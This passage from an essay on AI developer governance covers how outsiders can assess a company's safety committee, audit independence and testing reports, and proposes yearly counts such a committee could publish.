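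Prosecutors normally ask these questions only after something has gone wrong, and outsiders may do less checking afterwards than they used to. According to the law firm Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026), the Justice Department announced in March 2026 that it would not impose a monitor, an outsider who watches over a company after a case, on companies that report their own misconduct and fully cooperate. A board can ask its own managers the same questions every year.

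### What outsiders can learn

Someone with only public documents can do part of the first step and small parts of the last two. Company filings show who sits on the safety committee, and old copies of a safety framework show what the company has loosened. Comparing the reports that developers publish with new models can reveal tests that appear in one report and are missing from the next. A missing test may have produced an unwelcome result, or it may just have become too easy. Former employees sometimes describe disputes in court or in the press, though their accounts usually give only one side.

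Some organisations publish external assessments of their audit offices. The FIU Office of Internal Audit's *External Quality Assurance Reviews* page, for example, includes the assessments from 2019 and 2024. An AI developer could do the same after removing security details.

Reading the findings log, the drafts, the budget requests and most contracts requires inside access. Outsiders can therefore sometimes show that a function lacks independence, for instance because the chief executive chairs the committee it reports to, but they can almost never show that it has any. A regulator with the power to demand records can establish much more, provided it asks for the originals rather than a summary prepared for it.

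A committee could publish a few counts each year: how many findings the tester traced, how many of them someone had altered, how many budget requests management refused, and how many launches changed because of an objection. None of these figures would help a competitor or an attacker. Outsiders could use them to apply the sampling table themselves and notice if a company that used to trace 60 findings a year had quietly cut that to 20.
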